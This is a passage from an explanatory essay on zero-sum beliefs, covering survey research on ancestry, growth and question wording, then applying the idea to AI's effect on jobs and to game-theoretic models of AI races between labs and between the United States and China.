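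Immigrants scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrant parents or grandparents. Children and grandchildren of immigrants were in between, at 0.51. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also scored lower, even after the researchers accounted for immigration in respondents' own families. Chinoy and colleagues propose that this is because immigrants typically improved their own lives without making their neighbors worse off, and people around them noticed.

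Slavery is the opposite case, since enslavers gained by taking from the people they enslaved. Black respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.02 higher than other Black respondents. This comparison is imprecise because 44% of Black respondents did not know whether they had enslaved ancestors, and the main analysis counted them as having none.

The gap was much larger among White respondents, at 0.14. About 6% of them reported an enslaved ancestor, which could include indentured servants, prisoners of war and victims of the Holocaust. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller among Black Americans because slavery and the racism that followed affected all of them, whether or not their own ancestors were enslaved.

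Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any survey statement. In later waves, 4.8% of respondents said that their ancestors were among the Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War. The government interned roughly 120,000 people, far too few to have that many descendants. Of the six kinds of enslavement on the list, this one also had the strongest association with the index. People who tick "yes" carelessly may also tick "agree" on zero-sum statements, which would create a link between reported ancestral enslavement and zero-sum beliefs. Chinoy and colleagues report that their core results held among the most attentive respondents and with question wordings designed to counter this habit, though the specific figures for ancestral enslavement still warrant some caution.

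The county data are more convincing because they rely less on memory. Respondents had to know only where they and their relatives grew up, and the 1860 census gave the share of each county's population that was enslaved. People raised in counties with a larger share scored higher on zero-sum beliefs. The difference was small, at about 0.02 between a county where half the population was enslaved and one where nobody was.

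None of this shows that a family's experience caused its descendants' beliefs. Families that moved up economically, migrated or lived in particular counties also differed from other families in many other ways. Current beliefs may also affect how people remember the past, although measuring mobility from relatives' occupations gave similar results.

### Growing up in a growing economy

If scarcity produces zero-sum beliefs, as Foster argued about Mexican villagers, people who grow up during rapid growth should be less likely to hold them. The American data fit this prediction, since older Americans, who grew up when incomes were rising quickly, scored lower on zero-sum beliefs than people born later. But a survey in one country cannot easily separate the effect of growing up in a particular period from the effect of being old.

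Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which people in 72 countries placed themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone." Because countries grew quickly at different times, the researchers could compare people of the same age who had grown up under different conditions.

The analysis used answers from about 91,000 people, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each extra percentage point of annual growth during a person's first 20 years went with a zero-sum belief score about 0.004 lower. That is a small difference, since an extra point of growth for 20 years leaves an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise be. Someone raised with 5% annual growth would be expected to score about 0.015 lower than someone raised with 1%. The direction supports Foster, but childhood growth can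 explain very little of the variation in people's beliefs.

The survey also doesn't settle Hirsch's suggestion that richer societies compete more over things that growth cannot supply, such as rank or seaside land, because its question is only about wealth, which can grow.

As in the American results, people worldwide who gave more zero-sum answers also placed themselves further to the left on average and were more favorable to both redistribution and limits on immigration. However, the single worldwide question is a poor substitute for the American index. Among the 8,801 American respondents who answered both, the correlation was only 0.18, so the two measures shared about 3% of their variation. The worldwide findings are therefore better evidence about beliefs on getting rich than about a general zero-sum outlook.

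### What agreement means

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how readily people agree with zero-sum statements. If a fixed amount of wealth is divided between rich and poor, the poor must get poorer when the rich get richer, and the rich must get poorer when the poor get richer. Somebody who believes the total is fixed should agree equally with both statements. Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, asked Americans which of the two they agreed with more, and 83% chose the one in which the rich get richer.

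The researchers then had separate groups rate their agreement with each version. In the United States, the odds of a higher rating were 6.6 times as great for the version in which the rich gain. The figure was 4.0 in Britain and 12.9 in India, and a third study found the same pattern in China. Many people who agree that the rich get richer at the expense of the poor apparently believe that wealth moves only from the poor to the rich. Like the asymmetric beliefs that Roberts and Davidai studied, this is closer to a belief in exploitation than to a belief in a fixed total.

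Order also mattered for immigration and jobs. Americans and Britons agreed much more that increased immigration means fewer jobs than that more jobs mean less immigration. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a person could sensibly believe both that immigration reduces jobs and that plentiful jobs attract immigrants.

Part of the effect may come from wording rather than beliefs about power or exploitation. People agreed more that more hours of cloud mean fewer hours of sunshine than that fewer hours of sunshine mean more hours of cloud. Beliefs about exploitation don't apply to the weather, so the first version probably just sounds more natural.

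These results matter for the American index because its citizenship statement covers only the belief that noncitizens gain at the expense of citizens. Believing that citizens gain at the expense of noncitizens doesn't raise a person's score. Including both statements might change which party looks more zero-sum about immigration. Smithson and Shou recommend testing every order of a statement, at least when designing a survey.

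Agreement with a zero-sum statement doesn't show whether a person is wrong, however well the statement is worded. For example, the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game (BZSG) scale includes the statement "The wealth of a few is acquired at the expense of many," which could accurately describe a country whose rulers live off bribes and confiscated land. If such countries also tend to be poor, accurate observation may partly explain why people in poorer countries score higher.

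A low score doesn't prove that someone's beliefs are accurate either. The mobility questions in the American survey were about rank, and one family can rise in rank only if another falls. Yet people whose families had risen were less likely to think that gains come at others' expense.

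## Zero-sum claims about AI, jobs and races

Two common claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are zero-sum. One is that the number of jobs is fixed, so any work AI does leaves less for people. The other is that the companies or countries developing AI are in a race that only one can win. Many people arguing about these claims have money or influence at stake, but that doesn't change who would gain or lose.

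### Jobs and the lump of labor fallacy

The lump of labor fallacy is the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work. David Schloss probably named it in 1891, according to *LOMPIGHEID* (2018), a blog essay on the idea's history. Schloss was writing about workers who opposed piecework because they thought anyone who produced as much as possible was taking jobs from the unemployed.

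Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product, and AI halves both the labor needed per unit and the price per unit. The number of workers the industry now needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. Each unit takes half as much labor, so the industry needs 100 × 2ᵉ ÷ 2 workers.

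| Price elasticity | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

The amount of work is fixed only when the elasticity is 0. At 0.5, the industry sells 41% more and still loses 29 jobs, so someone can expect AI to shrink an occupation without committing the fallacy.

*There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives real examples of how technology affects employment. Fertilizer doesn't replace farm workers directly, but it makes food cheaper without making people eat much more, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, but teller employment held up because banks opened more branches. It fell later, when smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch.

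Job losses in one industry don't show that the whole economy has fewer jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 29% less on the product and can spend the savings on something else. If other industries employ as many people per dollar, they gain 29 jobs, the same number that were lost.

In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz accuses people who predict permanent mass unemployment of the lump of labor fallacy. He points out that farming fell from roughly a third of American employment in the early 20th century to about 2% in 2017, while workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. He also says the United States lost about a million bookkeepers after spreadsheets arrived but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods has a limit, since few households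 want a third car, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has reached its limit.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

The economist Anton Korinek accepts that new jobs will appear but thinks AI could do those too. He made this argument three months before George's essay, in the *New York Times* roundtable *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?* (Autor, Korinek and Sarin, 2026). Tractors could not do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into, but a sufficiently general AI could learn a new job sooner than a person and do it for less.

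George's charge is fair against anyone who reasons that a task done by AI must leave one fewer for humans, but it doesn't answer Korinek, who does not assume a fixed amount of work. People could want more and more thinking done even as employers need fewer people to do it.

Korinek's scenario isn't zero-sum either, because total output grows, possibly very fast. Workers could still lose, depending on who receives the gains. In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), the economist Pascual Restrepo expects most income in such an economy to go to the owners of computing resources. He suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

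The effect of automation on wages depends heavily on how far it goes. In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek describes a simulation in which automation at first raises wages, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse once machines can do about 80% of tasks, though this threshold depends on the numbers he chose. The paper behind it, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh), also describes a case in which automation is slow enough for wages to rise forever.

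Other economists answer that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains this with two farmers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, so she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows. Adam, with a new technology, can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, so he gives up 4. Adam is better at growing both, but they both gain if he grows carrots and trades Betty between 2 and 4 of them for each of her bananas. Economists call this comparative advantage.

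The argument shows that Betty will have something to sell, but not that an office worker will earn a good wage. If AI can write a report for 50 cents and a person can write two equally good ones in an hour, no employer will pay that person more than $1 an hour to write them. Trade cannot leave Betty worse off than she would be alone, because she can always go back to growing her own carrots, but most workers have no farm to go back to. Korinek made the same point about wages in an interview, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), saying that people could still work but might not earn enough to live on.

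Hendrickson acknowledges that his argument requires wages to fall relative to the cost of computing. He expects cheaper labor to encourage firms to invent new tasks for people, which would limit the fall. Some jobs may also escape competition from AI because customers want a human to do them, or because the work calls for human moral judgment, as *What will remain for people to do* argues. It is unclear how many people these jobs could employ.

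### Employment since ChatGPT

So far, AI has not caused visible job losses across the American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that were present throughout, so it probably overstates growth in the wider economy.

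Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

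Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against high rates as the explanation. But it shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. AI probably explains part of the gap, though these data can't show how much.

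A loss of this kind can occur while the total grows, because the total combines everyone's gains and losses. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%. Such losses can also last a long time. The economist David Autor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), says working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising during early industrialization. A hand weaver who lost a living to the mechanical loom was right to see it as a loss, even if the economy was growing.

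The growing total doesn't prove George right, because employment might have grown faster without AI, and Korinek's prediction concerns systems that can do nearly all human work. But the record is evidence against the assumption that a job disappears as soon as AI can do its main task. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI now helps to read many scans, but radiologists also check patients' histories and decide how urgent a case is, and hospitals are short of them.

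### What people believe about AI and work

Many people expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026, *PNAS*) analyzed answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that in most countries the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

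According to the University of Vienna, people who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged. To test whether the view caused these differences, the researchers ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read a scenario in which AI replaced human labor, and others read one in which it created jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI.

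The experiments show that the belief has consequences, but they don't show that it is false or zero-sum. A person can think, as Korinek does, that AI will both reduce the number of jobs and make the world richer.

The conference poster *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) tested zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI more directly. It reports ten studies in which these beliefs made people more averse to AI because they saw it as a threat to human identity. Participants responded by denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. This is weak evidence, because Wang published only a short abstract, without sample sizes, effect sizes or question wordings. Some of these beliefs could also be accurate. If people value being better than anything else at chess or writing, they lose that positional good when AI overtakes them.

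### Three kinds of race

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to take care, by testing their systems thoroughly, or to hurry. The payoffs below are made up, and A's comes first in each pair. In this version, the developers divide a fixed prize worth 6, so the race is zero-sum.

| Zero-sum | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

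Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Agreeing to take care would gain them nothing, because each gets 3 whether both hurry or both take care.

Now suppose that when both hurry, accidents cost each of them 1.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Hurrying is still the better choice for each developer, since it yields 5 instead of 3 if the other takes care and 2 instead of 1 if the other hurries. But when both hurry, each gets 2, and each would have got 3 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The rivalry is rational but not zero-sum, because both developers would gain from an enforceable agreement to take care.

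Finally, suppose that hurrying alone brings no lasting lead, so it pays only 2 instead of 5.

| Stag hunt | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is taking care or hurrying. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Neither developer wants to break an agreement to take care if it is confident that the other will keep it.

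The risk of an accident can turn a zero-sum race into another kind. Suppose that, in the zero-sum table, there is a 10% chance when both developers hurry of an accident that lowers each one's payoff by 10. Each developer's expected payoff from hurrying together then falls from 3 to 2, which produces the prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is above 20%, that payoff falls below 1, and a developer who expects the other to hurry does better by taking care. Both sides can't end up worse off in a strictly zero-sum race, so anyone who thinks a shared accident is a serious possibility should not call the race zero-sum.

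### Are the United States and China in a race?

The US government's AI plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance its goal. Dominance is zero-sum because two countries can't both dominate the same field. But the plan also promises economic benefits, which one country can gain without taking them from another.

The main argument for a real rivalry is that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain lasting dominance, known as a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this idea through American policy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues more generally that the competition is a struggle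 between two countries that want different world orders. To the extent that they want opposite things, each country gains influence at the other's expense.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead in AI would last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but releasing o1 showed competitors that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson conclude that going faster can help a rival catch up, and that AI competition has no finish line unless the leader is willing to disable its rival by force or threats.

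Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking equipment for decades, because these technologies depend on manufacturing skill and enormous investment. Advanced AI also needs chips and power plants, so it may be harder to copy than the o1 example suggests. An AI that rapidly improved itself could also turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. They expect diminishing returns and hardware shortages to prevent this, but if they are wrong, the benefit of hurrying alone could be very large.

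A large payoff would still not make the race zero-sum, because both sides could lose. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country that feared permanent defeat might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and that a system nobody knew how to control could harm everyone. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't quite match what people want. He could be right about which danger is greater even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where hurrying is each side's best choice but both would be better off if they could agree to slow down.

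Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and both would benefit from trade and from avoiding accidents or military escalation. This is a good argument against treating AI as a fixed prize, but it doesn't establish that the situation is a stag hunt. That depends on whether a country would do worse by racing ahead than by cooperating, and racing ahead could bring a military advantage, which two countries can't both have over each other.

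Colin Kahl, a former US defense official, takes a position between these two. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into areas such as advanced models, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots and factories. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, but China could still lead in applying AI to industry. Kahl expects neither country to win outright and recommends that the United States keep competing while working with China on shared risks.

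Competition in several areas can still be zero-sum overall, since each area could be a separate zero-sum contest. Both countries are more likely to gain if they have different priorities, as the buyer and seller of the car did. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through its industries and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Assuming that China has the same aims as America could therefore be a fixed-pie assumption. But published strategies are imperfect evidence of a government's aims, and China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring general AI.

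### Races between labs

A race between companies developing advanced AI has different payoffs from a race between nations. The companies compete for customers, but in a growing market several can increase their sales at once. Market share is zero-sum because the shares always add up to 100%, but a company can lose share and still make more money. The companies also compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers, so one company's gain may be another's loss, at least in the short run.

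The contest would be closer to winner-take-all if one lab stayed dominant. Arbel and Tokson consider lasting dominance unlikely because customers can easily switch between models and the labs often overtake one another, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

If labs in the same country are in a prisoner's dilemma, their government can require all of them to run the same safety tests, so that none falls behind by being careful. No authority can impose such a rule on both the United States and China, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying. American companies therefore often argue that domestic rules would help China. That could be true of a rule that slowed American labs a lot and prevented few accidents, but it has to be shown for each rule.

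A lab's interests may also differ from its country's. Transformer notes that Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies appeal to an American victory, but they want opposite policies from the government.

Talk of a race could also help create one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts it to invest more. In the stag hunt table, a developer that is convinced its rival will hurry should hurry too, even though both would prefer that neither hurried. Arbel and Tokson base their argument on how states behave and don't cite an experiment on the word "race." Researchers could test the word's effect by giving all participants the same payoffs, describing the game to some as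 a race and to others as a joint project, and comparing how often each group chose to hurry.
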